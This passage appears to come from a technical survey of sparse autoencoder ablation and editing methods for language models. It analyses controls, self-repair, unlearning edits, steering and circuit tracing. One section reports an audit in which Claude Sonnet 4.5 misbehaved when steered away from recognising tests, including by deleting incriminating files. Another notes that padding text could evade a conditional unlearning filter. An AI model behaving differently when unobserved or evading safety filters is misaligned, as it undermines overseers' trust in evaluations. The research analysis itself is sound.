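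A more informative experiment would ablate latents that strongly affect a behaviour, such as the nine that Hoang and colleagues zeroed to disrupt a labelling task. It would then measure perplexity on unrelated text, the coherence of long generated passages, and accuracy on problems that require written solutions. Ablating equally active latents not connected to the behaviour would show how much of the damage comes from removing any latents.

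## What an ablation result proves about the model

When a behaviour weakens after an ablation, researchers may draw any of three conclusions about the latent they removed. The first is that the latent contributes to the behaviour, meaning that it pushes the output towards that behaviour in the unedited model. The second is that the model depends on the latent, meaning that it performs the behaviour less well, or not at all, when the latent is removed. The third and strongest is that the model has no way to produce the behaviour except through the latent.

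Ablating a latent can leave a behaviour unchanged even if the latent contributes to it. Suppose an early component adds 2 to the score of the right answer, and a later one adds 2 only if the early one has not. Ablating the early component leaves the score unchanged, although that component supplied the whole 2 in the unedited model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the direct effect of an ablation from its total effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when the experimenter removes a component but holds all later components at their original values. The total effect is the change when the later components can respond. In the example, the direct effect is −2 and the total effect is 0.

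A direct effect is therefore evidence that a component contributes, even when ablating it changes nothing overall. But the direct effect doesn't measure contributions that pass through later layers. In McGrath and colleagues' experiments, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

Showing that a behaviour depends on a feature requires a total effect and evidence that the ablation didn't simply damage the model. It is much harder to show that the feature is the only route to the behaviour, because that is a claim about everything the experimenter did not remove. The behaviour has to stay absent under other prompts, in other tasks that draw on the same knowledge, and after deliberate attempts to bring it back.

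### When the whole model is damaged

An ablation that leaves a model unable to write a coherent sentence lowers the rate of almost any behaviour, such as lying, insulting people or writing French, so the drop is a false positive for the behaviour's dependence on the ablated feature.

*Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter model. In each of ten cycles, Kapelko ablated up to 50 latents that responded more to false statements than to true ones, then fine-tuned the model on false statements. A deception score fell after every ablation and recovered during fine-tuning. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 41.5 to 56.5 over the ten cycles, and Kapelko infers that deception is entangled with general language ability.

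Kapelko acknowledges that the experiment had no control runs with random latents. Most of the rise in perplexity happened during fine-tuning, so repeated training on false statements might have caused it whichever latents Kapelko removed. The deception score is also based on latent values instead of the model's text, so zeroing the highest-scoring latents would lower the score even if the model kept producing falsehoods.

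### Matched controls

A control ablation removes latents that have no known connection to the behaviour. If the behaviour falls as much as it did under the target ablation, the choice of latents made no difference.

The simplest control ablates a random set of latents, matching only the number ablated in the experiment, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does. This control can be very weak if the random latents come from the whole dictionary. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of 100, an average latent is active on 0.6% of tokens. Sixteen random latents would all be inactive on about nine tokens in ten, and ablating them would change nothing on those tokens.

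Controls should therefore be active about as often as the targets. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to do this, though not for an ablation. It ranked the live latents in each SAE by how often they were active, then paired each target with an unused control of nearly the same rank. Before matching, the two groups' average frequencies differed by 0.715 standard deviations. Allowing a gap of at most 5 percentile points reduced this difference to 0.034, but only 55% of the targets could be matched. With a limit of 20 points, 86% could be matched, and the difference was 0.165. Strict matching makes a comparison fairer but may exclude the most unusual latents, which are often the interesting ones.

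Two latents can be active equally often and still contribute vectors of very different lengths. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) accounts for this by adding random latents to the control set until their combined contribution is about as long as the target's. If the target's contribution has length 10, this might take ten control latents, each contributing a vector of length 3.2 at right angles to the others. The control then has more latents than the target, so a careful study would also run a control with the same number of latents.

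*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared each latent that responds to a single token with five random latents of similar activation strength, ablated at the same positions in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating the single-token latents did more damage to the relevant token's score. Activation strength alone can't explain this difference, which held even among the quarter of latents with the weakest activations. The rank-biserial correlation, where 0 means no tendency either way and 1 means that ablating the single-token latent always did more damage, was 0.27 to 0.43 in that quarter and 0.69 to 0.83 in the strongest quarter.

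The control ablations in that study had almost no effect, but the researchers measured the effect on the token tied to the target latent, and a control latent may well affect some other word. Experiments with matched controls therefore still need a separate fluency check on both the control runs and the target run. This check should be about as easy to fail as the behaviour itself, so a multiple-choice test would be a poor check on a behaviour that takes many correct steps.

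### When nothing changes

An ablation can also have no effect for reasons that have little to do with the feature's importance. The simplest is that the latent was never active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) ablated the latents that best matched 22 known features in two SAEs, one of them deliberately poor. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 ablations had exactly zero effect because the matched latent was inactive whenever its feature appeared alone. One of these latents had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its feature, high enough to count as recovery in the study. Two latents in the good SAE had no effect for the same reason, despite similarities above 0.9999. Reporting how often a latent was active at the edited positions would reveal such cases.

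A latent may matter even if ablating it has no effect, because other latents may carry the same information. Suppose a later layer makes the model write French whenever its reading along some direction exceeds 3, and two latents each add 4 to that reading. Ablating either one leaves a reading of 4, so the model still writes French, while ablating both stops it. Testing latents one at a time would suggest that neither matters. This is likely wherever a dictionary has split a concept, as the largest Claude dictionary split San Francisco into eleven latents.

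The reconstruction error can carry the information too. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that no edit to latents can reach the error, and proposes that the fidelity of the reconstruction,

1 − ‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖

limits what an analysis of latents can establish. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, this is 1 − 0.32/5.26, or 0.94. Like explained variance, it treats all directions alike, so it is only a rough guide.

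### Self-repair

Later layers can make up for a missing component. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added to the score of the model's original answer.

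In one example, ablating layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the leading answer's score. Late feed-forward layers, which usually lower that score, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that adds 2.0 would lower the score by only about 0.6. Larger losses came with larger responses. This relation was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response.

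Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their smaller models. They define self-repair as

Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. On average it was incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the prediction improved.

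Some of this comes from normalisation, which enlarges what remains when an ablation shortens the activation. If the enlargement is by a factor r and nothing else responds, the change in score is

Δlogit = (r − 1) × logit + r × ΔDE

A score of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and r = 1.02 give 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so an enlargement of 2% hides more than half of the head's effect. As a rough indication, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. In one head of Pythia-160M, zero ablation led to an enlargement on every token they examined, compared with 91% of tokens for resample ablation. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the rescaling factor fixed.

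A small total effect can hide a large contribution when a backup component takes over, but it can also be accurate. In another of Rushing and Nanda's examples, a component adds 1.0 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the earlier component removes both changes, so the score falls by 0.3. This matches the component's net contribution in the unedited model, which the direct effect of 1.0 overstates.

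Cancellation of this kind seems to be common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and the later layer adjusted its correction to the strength of the earlier layer's output. This happens in ordinary runs, without any ablation. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

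These experiments concern whole layers and attention heads. McGrath and colleagues list self-repair for individual features as an open question, so the 70% figure can't be applied to SAE latents. It helps to run an ablation twice, once with later components held at their original values and once with them free to respond. A large gap between the two results shows that later components compensated. Ablating the likely backups as well can then test whether the behaviour depends on the group. Finding all the backups may be difficult, since the neurons responsible for self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's tests changed from prompt to prompt.

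### One French latent in Gemma 3

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 study of Google's Gemma 3, tests separately whether an ablation removes the model's ability to produce a language and its ability to understand it. Suppressing a single French latent stopped the model from producing French, but it could still understand French, and its MMLU performance was intact. The researchers conclude that such edits change what the model tends to write but leave its knowledge in place.

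The ablation left MMLU performance intact, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that French production depends on the latent. It is also clear evidence that the model can access knowledge of French without the latent.

The researchers' inference that production and comprehension rely on separate mechanisms is less certain. Writing French requires a long run of correct choices, while understanding a French sentence may need only part of the same information. Losing some of that information could therefore stop the model from writing French but not from understanding it. An edit that impaired comprehension but spared production would make the case for separate mechanisms much stronger.

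The latent might also control which language the model writes in. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), changing one latent at one layer switched the output language of two Gemma models with up to 90% success. A model whose French latent is off may still be able to write French but default to English. One could test this by supplying the first half of a French paragraph and measuring how well the edited model predicts the rest.

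"Unlearning" is therefore a misleading name for this kind of ablation. Unlearning how to make a pathogen would mean losing the knowledge, but a model that only stops writing about it may still use that knowledge to answer a multiple-choice question or check someone else's plan. Farrell and colleagues tested biology knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which may be one reason setting latents to zero had so little effect. An ablation applied while the model runs also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who can switch it off gets the original model back.

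To show that an ablation deleted something from a model, researchers would have to try to recover it and fail. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) proposes testing whether the missing features can be restored inside the model without retraining it. Fine-tuning is another test, but because a model can also learn a behaviour it never had, the edited model has to be compared with one that never had the behaviour. For example, if a model edited to remove French relearns it much faster than a similar model that never knew French, some of its French survived the edit. Traces of fine-tuning documents also appear in the reconstruction error, which is another reason to doubt that removing latents deletes what a model has learned.

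### An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), a report on the model's pre-release testing, includes an audit with random-latent controls. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might have depended on recognising tests. The researchers looked for directions related to this recognition, some from SAE latents and some from differences between activations on contrasting prompts, and steered against them by subtracting them at a fixed strength. This could push the model towards treating a scenario as real, which zeroing a latent would not necessarily do.

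The main test used 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence before an audit. Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in over 80% of them and never misbehaved. Every steering vector reduced these remarks. The model misbehaved in 8–9% of scenarios with the most effective vectors and in 0–5% with most of the others. Ten random SAE vectors of the same length also reduced the remarks, but by less, and caused no misbehaviour.

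The random vectors are good evidence that a push of this size isn't enough by itself to cause misbehaviour. The smallest increases mean little, since a model with a true misbehaviour rate of 3% would still show no misbehaviour in 100 scenarios about one time in twenty. A rise to 8% or 9% is harder to dismiss, although it is the highest of several results. A stricter control would use latents that are active on the same scenarios but are unrelated to testing, such as latents for company emails.

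Anthropic excluded garbled responses, which removes the most obvious false positives. But the researchers chose the steering strengths by trial and error, and milder damage could remain. In one example, the model deleted incriminating files without any of its usual reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

The audit is therefore evidence that, in some scenarios, the model's good behaviour depended on directions related to recognising tests. It also gives weak evidence that these directions contribute to good behaviour when the model isn't steered. In a set of 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, the latents' values predicted slightly better than chance which of the responses that didn't mention testing would be misaligned.

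The model still behaved well in more than 90% of the scenarios under the most effective steering, so recognising tests was probably not the only reason for its good behaviour. In a set of scenarios about financial crime, steering caused no misbehaviour. Anthropic takes such results as signs that the model is "genuinely fairly aligned". But a null result may mean that other directions still carried the information that the scenario was a test, or that later layers compensated for the edit.

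### Reading an invented result

Suppose a model shows some behaviour on 90% of prompts. Ablating a group of latents lowers this rate to 50% and raises perplexity by 10%. Ablating control groups, whose latents match the targets in size and frequency, lowers the rate to 75% on average. Removing any latents of this size and frequency therefore explains about 15 points of the 40-point fall, and the other 25 are specific to the target group. The behaviour is two-thirds as common after the target ablation as after the control ablations.

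How much the 25-point difference means depends on how much the control groups vary. A fall of 40 points is clearly unusual if ablating twenty control groups caused falls of between 5 and 22 points, but not if several caused falls of nearly 40. The controls' perplexity matters too. If it rose by 10%, as it did with the target ablation, general damage was about equal and is unlikely to explain the difference. If it rose by only 2%, the target ablation did more general damage, which may explain some of the 25 points.

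If the controls were consistent and raised perplexity as much as ablating the latents did, the behaviour depends partly on the latents. They are not its only route, because the model still shows the behaviour on half the prompts with the latents set to zero. Even a fall to 0% would not have proved that they were the only route, unless other prompts, related tasks and attempts at restoration had also failed to bring the behaviour back.

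## Ways to edit the model with fewer side effects

An edit can do unnecessary damage if it targets a latent that hardly affects the behaviour, suppresses the latent too much, applies where the concept is absent, or uses a direction that also moves other latents. Researchers have proposed remedies for each problem, and for the errors that build up when an edit covers several layers. The evidence for partial suppression, conditional edits and residualised dictionaries includes experiments that lower latents or set them to zero. The evidence for choosing latents by their effects, screening them in advance and designing new directions comes only from amplifying latents or adding directions, so those gains may not carry over to ablation.

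### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

A latent that is active on a word need not make the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, therefore give each latent two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction favours most when compared with the model's output vectors. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest in the model's predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

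P = (1 − r/V) p

The output score is P with the edit minus P without it. For a highly ranked token, the factor in brackets is close to 1, so the score is roughly how much the edit raises the token's probability.

For example, a layer 8 latent that is active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A layer 22 latent for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, high input scores were typical of early layers, and high output scores were typical of late layers.

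Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The test is scored out of 2, and the scores for fine-tuning and prompting come from the original AxBench results.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
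| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's claimed two- to threefold improvement is relative to the lower SAE scores in the original AxBench results. Compared with the unfiltered latents in the same experiment, filtering improves the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Filtering also drops every concept whose latent scores too low, so the filtered average covers fewer concepts than the averages for fine-tuning and prompting. The filter doesn't help someone steer towards a dropped concept unless another latent represents it.

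The output score measures the effect of amplifying a latent, so a latent that is rarely active could score well even though ablating it would change almost nothing. A score for ablation would have to set latents to zero on prompts where they are active. The gradient estimates of Guo and colleagues, which usually predicted the sign of an ablation's effect, are probably a better starting point.

Choosing latents one at a time can also miss some that represent the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering improves when the selection includes latents with similar representations, as expected if the dictionary has split a concept across several latents.

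### Screening latents before the edit

Duan tried to predict each latent's side effects from properties measurable without editing the model. These include the geometry of the latent's encoder and decoder vectors, how many other latents tend to be active with it, and its logit footprint, which is how much its decoder direction would change the token scores if applied directly to the output. A regression relates these properties to measured side effects and then ranks latents that were not used to fit it.

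The study measured 300 latents in each of four models. An edit is stable if it changes the token scores in a similar direction in every context. Collateral change is the number of later latents that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in token scores. The table uses new text to compare the latents that the regression ranked cleanest with those it ranked messiest. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

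| Model | Stability, cleanest and messiest | Collateral change, cleanest and messiest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.68 and 0.71* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 and 0.214* | 0.433 and 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 and 0.212* | 0.209 and 0.281 |

Screening improved both measures only in GPT-2 small, and the improvement in collateral change there was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. In Llama, screening reduced collateral change by about a quarter but did not make the effects noticeably more stable. The 4% reduction in Gemma is too small to be of much use. These comparisons are also between the best-ranked and worst-ranked latents, which overstates the benefit of screening. Compared with randomly chosen latents, the stability gain in GPT-2 small was 0.032, less than half the gain in the table.

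The most informative property also varied by model. Crowding among decoder directions was the best single predictor in GPT-2 small, the logit footprint best predicted collateral change in Pythia and Llama, and the length of the encoder vector was the best predictor in Gemma. When Duan replaced the Llama dictionary with one four times as wide, the regression still predicted side effects, but screening now improved only stability. A user would therefore have to steer a few hundred latents to fit a new regression for each model and dictionary, so the method saves work only when choosing from many more latents than that.

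### Suppressing a latent partly

Zero ablation removes every activation of a latent, even though some of its values may indicate the target concept and others something else. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, propose a gentler edit called Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities. They take a labelled dataset, such as news articles about world affairs, sports, business and science, and estimate how each latent's values are distributed for each concept. If p(x | c) is the density of the value x on text about concept c, the probability that the value came from the target concept is

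π(x) = p(x | target) / Σ p(x | c)

where the sum covers all the concepts, including the target. The edit replaces x with

x′ = (1 − π(x)) x

if x is within 2.5 standard deviations of the latent's mean on the target concept. Values outside this range stay the same because the density estimates there are unreliable.

Suppose the target concept is sports and a latent has the value 8. If the density at 8 is 0.30 for sports and 0.10 for the other three concepts combined, π is 0.75 and the edit lowers the value to 2. If all four densities are equal at some other value, π is 0.25 and the edit keeps three-quarters of that value.

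Fereidouni and colleagues compared this with full ablation, which sets the latents most active on the target concept to zero. They measured selectivity as the drop in the model's accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts. On the news articles, using a dictionary of 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, attenuation and full ablation were almost equally selective, at 0.601 and 0.602. But full ablation raised perplexity by 4.76, while attenuation raised it by 0.23.

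Averaged over five datasets, fully ablating latents from the same dictionary raised perplexity by 3.8, while attenuating them raised it by only 0.18 and was more selective (0.41 against 0.28). AURA, an older method that scales each latent by a fixed factor, was slightly more selective than attenuation (0.44) but raised perplexity by 0.42. These results are direct evidence that zeroing latents can make a model worse at predicting text. But fully ablating the model's ordinary neurons raised perplexity by 18.3 on average, so working with latents did reduce the damage.

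Attenuation needs labelled text for the target concept and for the alternatives, and more precise density estimates take more computation. The formula also assumes that all the concepts are equally common. If only 1% of the text were about sports and the rest were split evenly among the other three concepts, π in the example would be about 0.08 instead of 0.75, so the edit would suppress the latent far too much. The edit can also suppress too little, because it leaves unusually high values unchanged when they fall outside the 2.5-standard-deviation range.

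### Editing only where the concept is present

Another way to limit damage is to edit the model only when the text is about the target topic. When Farrell and colleagues tried to remove dangerous biology knowledge, their edit applied wherever a chosen latent was active, whatever the rest of the text was about. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) first check whether the input as a whole is about the topic. They calculate the share of its tokens on which at least one chosen latent is active, and compare it with a threshold set at the 95th percentile of the same share on Wikipedia text. If the share exceeds the threshold, they clamp all the chosen latents to a large negative value on every token, and otherwise they change nothing.

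They tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using only questions the model originally answered correctly regardless of the order of the options. MT-Bench consists of open-ended questions, and a language model scores the answers from 1 to 10.

| Edit | Dangerous biology questions | MMLU questions | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 100% | 7.36 |
| Clamping wherever a latent is active | 59.2% | 99.0% | 7.33 |
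| Clamping only on flagged inputs | 29.6% | 99.3% | 7.78 |
| Representation Misdirection for Unlearning | 50.0% | 99.5% | 7.21 |

The conditional clamp brought accuracy on the dangerous questions close to the 25% expected from guessing, and did no more damage elsewhere than the unconditional clamp. It can be stronger because most harmless text never triggers it. However, the MMLU questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, but not ordinary biology, where the edit is most likely to be triggered by mistake. Accuracy fell only on human ageing, the subject closest to biology, by 2.4 points.

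Padding a question with unrelated text might also make the threshold easy to evade. If a dangerous question of 50 tokens activates the chosen latents on 20 of them, the share is 40%. Adding 950 tokens of unrelated text, 2% of which activate the latents, lowers the share to about 4%. Whether that is below the threshold depends on the latents and the text used to set the threshold.

Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, provide evidence on conditional edits that are closer to ablation. They wanted models to give answers that people prefer. From pairs of preferred and rejected answers, they worked out which latents tend to be more active in the rejected answers to different kinds of prompt. For each new prompt, they select the latents linked to rejected answers for that kind of prompt, and lower them only on tokens where they are active:

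f′ = max(f − αM, 0)

Here f is the latent's value, M is the highest value of any latent on that token, and α is the strength of the edit. When α is 1 or more, the edit is the same as zero ablation.

On Gemma 2 2B, the conditional edit raised the MT-Bench score from 3.91 to 4.39, while a fixed edit, which used the same latents for every prompt, lowered it to 3.49. On Gemma 2 9B, the conditional edit raised the score from 4.39 to 5.02, and the fixed edit lowered it slightly, to 4.33. The fixed edit also cut the smaller model's score on AlpacaEval, another test of open-ended answers, from 17.5 to 9.3, but barely changed its MMLU score.

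The conditional edit did not always help. It lowered the larger Gemma model's AlpacaEval score from 21.1 to 20.0. It also needs two SAEs and preference data, although 250 examples were enough. Wedgwood and colleagues found that the latents it changes mostly concern style and how the answer is organised. The results are therefore better evidence about adjusting how a model writes than about removing specific knowledge.

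### Designing a direction with fewer side effects

Adding a latent's decoder direction may be a poor way to steer a model towards the latent's concept. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, describe a latent that is active on months following a day, as in "1st of January". When they added its decoder direction to the activations of Gemma 2 2B, the model wrote the digits of years, which often follow such a month.

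Their alternative, SAE-Targeted Steering, uses the dictionary to measure what a vector does to the model's writing. They add the vector, let the model generate text, and then record how much the average value of each latent differs from its value on text written without the edit. They did this for 50,000 vectors, each at a strength that raised the model's loss by 0.5 nats, and fitted the linear function

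y = vM + b

where v is the added vector and y lists the changes in all the latents. The column Mⱼ is the direction that the fit predicts will raise latent j the most. The steering vector for that latent is

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

rescaled to unit length. The second term is meant to counteract changes that steering tends to cause whatever the vector.

This formula does not require the other latents to stay unchanged. Chalnev and colleagues also solved for vectors that the fit predicted would change only the target latent, but these performed much worse. The researchers suggest that the formula accounts for side effects through the choice of strength. A vector that disturbs many latents reaches the 0.5-nat limit at a lower strength, so its measured effect on the target is smaller and the fit favours less disruptive directions.

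For nine topics, GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text matched the topic and how coherent it was. The researchers scaled both ratings to between 0 and 1 and multiplied them. On Gemma 2 2B, the average at the best strength was 0.13 for decoder directions, 0.22 for difference-in-means vectors and 0.36 for the new method. On Gemma 2 9B, the averages were 0.22, 0.25 and 0.34 respectively, but difference-in-means did better than the new method on four of the nine topics.

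Part of the measured gain in coherence may be a judging error. Steering with the second term alone raised the coherence rating above that of the unedited model, but it also filled the text with proper nouns, which may have led GPT-4o-mini to rate the text too highly. Setting up the method also takes a lot of computation. If each of the 50,000 vectors needed the 896 passages of 32 tokens that the researchers used to measure single latents, the model would have to generate about 1.4 billion tokens. Subtracting the new vector might suppress a concept more cleanly than subtracting the decoder direction, but the researchers only tested steering towards topics.

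### Editing several layers at once

Editing several layers causes additional problems. Each layer carries forward much of the previous layer's activation, so SAEs trained separately on each layer learn much of the same information. If reconstructions replace the activations at several layers, the earlier replacements also distort the input to each later SAE.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, train each later SAE only on what is new at its layer. They fit a linear map with an offset from an earlier activation h₁ to a later one h₂, and train the SAE on the difference:

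r = h₂ − (Ah₁ + c)

The method reconstructs h₂ by adding the SAE's output to the prediction from the reconstructed earlier layer. These residualised SAEs explain less of the variance in the original activations than ordinary ones, but they preserve the model's predictions better. When reconstructions replaced the activations at four to seven layers of Gemma 2 9B at once, the loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09 nats, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 nats for ordinary SAEs. Even with residualised SAEs, the damage is severe, since the added loss multiplies perplexity by two to three. On Pythia-1.4B, ordinary SAEs did better at the lowest numbers of active latents.

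An edit that keeps each layer's reconstruction error avoids this problem, so the gain matters mainly for edits that run the model on reconstructions. The ablation tests are more relevant to removing a concept, and their results are mixed. The targeted perturbation test measures whether ablating latents linked to one concept affects only the classifier for that concept. When the researchers ablated latents in every selected layer of Gemma 2 9B, residualised SAEs scored 0.252 and ordinary ones 0.220. When they ablated a fixed total number across all layers, the scores were almost equal, at 0.118 and 0.121 respectively.

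On Pythia-1.4B, residualised SAEs did worse than ordinary SAEs at removing a spurious cue from a classifier, with a lower average score in all eight combinations of sparsity and ablation method. Six of their eight scores were negative, and Poduval and colleagues infer that ablating residualised SAEs' latents across layers can remove useful information along with the cue. Someone who wants to remove a spurious cue would therefore do better with ordinary SAEs, even though residualised ones preserve more of the model's predictions when reconstructions replace the activations at several layers.

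## Methods that decompose the model's computation

An SAE describes the activation at one layer, but not how the model computed it or what later layers do with it. Even an accurate description may use variables different from the ones the model computes with.

Suppose a model calculates floor areas. One layer represents length and width along separate directions, and later layers multiply them. If the training texts mention only a few kinds of space, such as tennis courts and parking bays, an SAE could learn one latent for each kind. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because it reconstructs every activation with one active latent, while separate latents for length and width would need two. The latents' labels would be accurate, but the model has no "tennis court" variable at this layer. The model could also compute the area of a room whose size did not appear in the texts, and the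 dictionary would not explain how.

This may happen less often in a language model, which does many tasks but only a few on any one text. Length and width are then rare across all text, and a small dictionary may not have room for a latent for every kind of space. The problem could get worse as dictionaries grow and have room for more of these latents.

### Transcoders

A transcoder uses sparse latents to imitate a step of the computation. The step is usually a feed-forward block, or MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The transcoder reads the block's input x and predicts its output. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method to models of biological cells, gives a loss of the form

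‖ŷ − MLP(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z lists the latents' values and ŷ is the prediction. An SAE with an L1 penalty has the same loss, except that its target is x itself.

A transcoder latent's encoder direction therefore shows what triggers part of the block's computation, and its decoder direction shows what that part adds to the output. With SAEs on either side of the block, the effect of an earlier latent on a later one passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so it depends on whatever else is active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed that transcoders separate the part of the effect that depends on the text from the part that doesn't. Ignoring normalisation, the direct contribution of latent i to a latent j in a later layer is

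zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i and eⱼ is the encoder direction of latent j. The dot product is the same for every text. If it is 0.5, latent i contributes 3 to latent j when its value is 6, and 1 when its value is 2.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. Transcoders address the gap between states and computation, but they still have a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty that encourages splitting and absorption. They can also match a block's output without computing it the way the block does. In the floor-area example, a transcoder could learn a latent that recognises a tennis court and outputs its area, which would predict the block's output correctly on the training texts without any multiplication.

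### Crosscoders

Crosscoders replace the separate, partly redundant SAEs of different layers with one shared dictionary. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced them in what they describe as a preliminary note. The encoder combines the activations from several layers into one list of latent values f, and each latent has a separate decoder direction for each layer. Training minimises a loss of the form

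‖x₁ − x̂₁‖² + ‖x₂ − x̂₂‖² + … + λS(f)

with one squared error for each layer and a penalty S for active latents.

The activations a crosscoder is trained on can also come from different models, which lets researchers look for latents that only one of the models uses. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to snapshots of a model during training to track when features appear and how they change.

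Both uses have problems. *fmxcoders* reports that the decoder directions of standard crosscoders have similar lengths across layers, as expected of latents that span many layers, but that on average only one or two layers effectively determine whether a latent is active. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that the latents exclusive to one model, which someone comparing two models most wants to understand, tend to be active on many tokens and to respond to unrelated things.

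Crosscoders can reduce duplicate features across layers, but a crosscoder trained on the residual stream still describes activations rather than the computation between them. It can show that a feature is present at layers 5 and 6 without showing what layer 6 does with it.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph traces how a model arrived at one particular next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build these graphs at Anthropic with a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the output of the feed-forward block in that layer and in every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is

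ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Wℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

where a₁ lists the values of the latents that read layer 1, and W₁→ℓ holds their decoder directions for layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million latents. About 235 were active on each token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

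Replacing the feed-forward blocks' outputs with these predictions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so it excluded the easiest cases.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first infer that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

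To study a single prompt, the researchers first correct the replacement model by adding back the reconstruction error at every layer and token. They also freeze the original run's normalisation factors and its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

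The graph has a node for each active latent, each prompt token, each reconstruction error and each likely next token. The edge from node s to node t has the strength

A = aₛ w

where aₛ is the value of s, and w adds up the paths from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention. Because everything between the latents is now linear, the edges into a latent add up to its value before the threshold is applied. Suppose a "Texas" latent receives 3 from a "Dallas" latent, 1 from a "state" latent and 0.5 from an error node. Its value is 4.5, and a ninth of it has no explanation, since error nodes have no incoming edges.

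Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute strengths of the edges and scale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If the matrix A now holds these scaled strengths, the influence of every node on every other is

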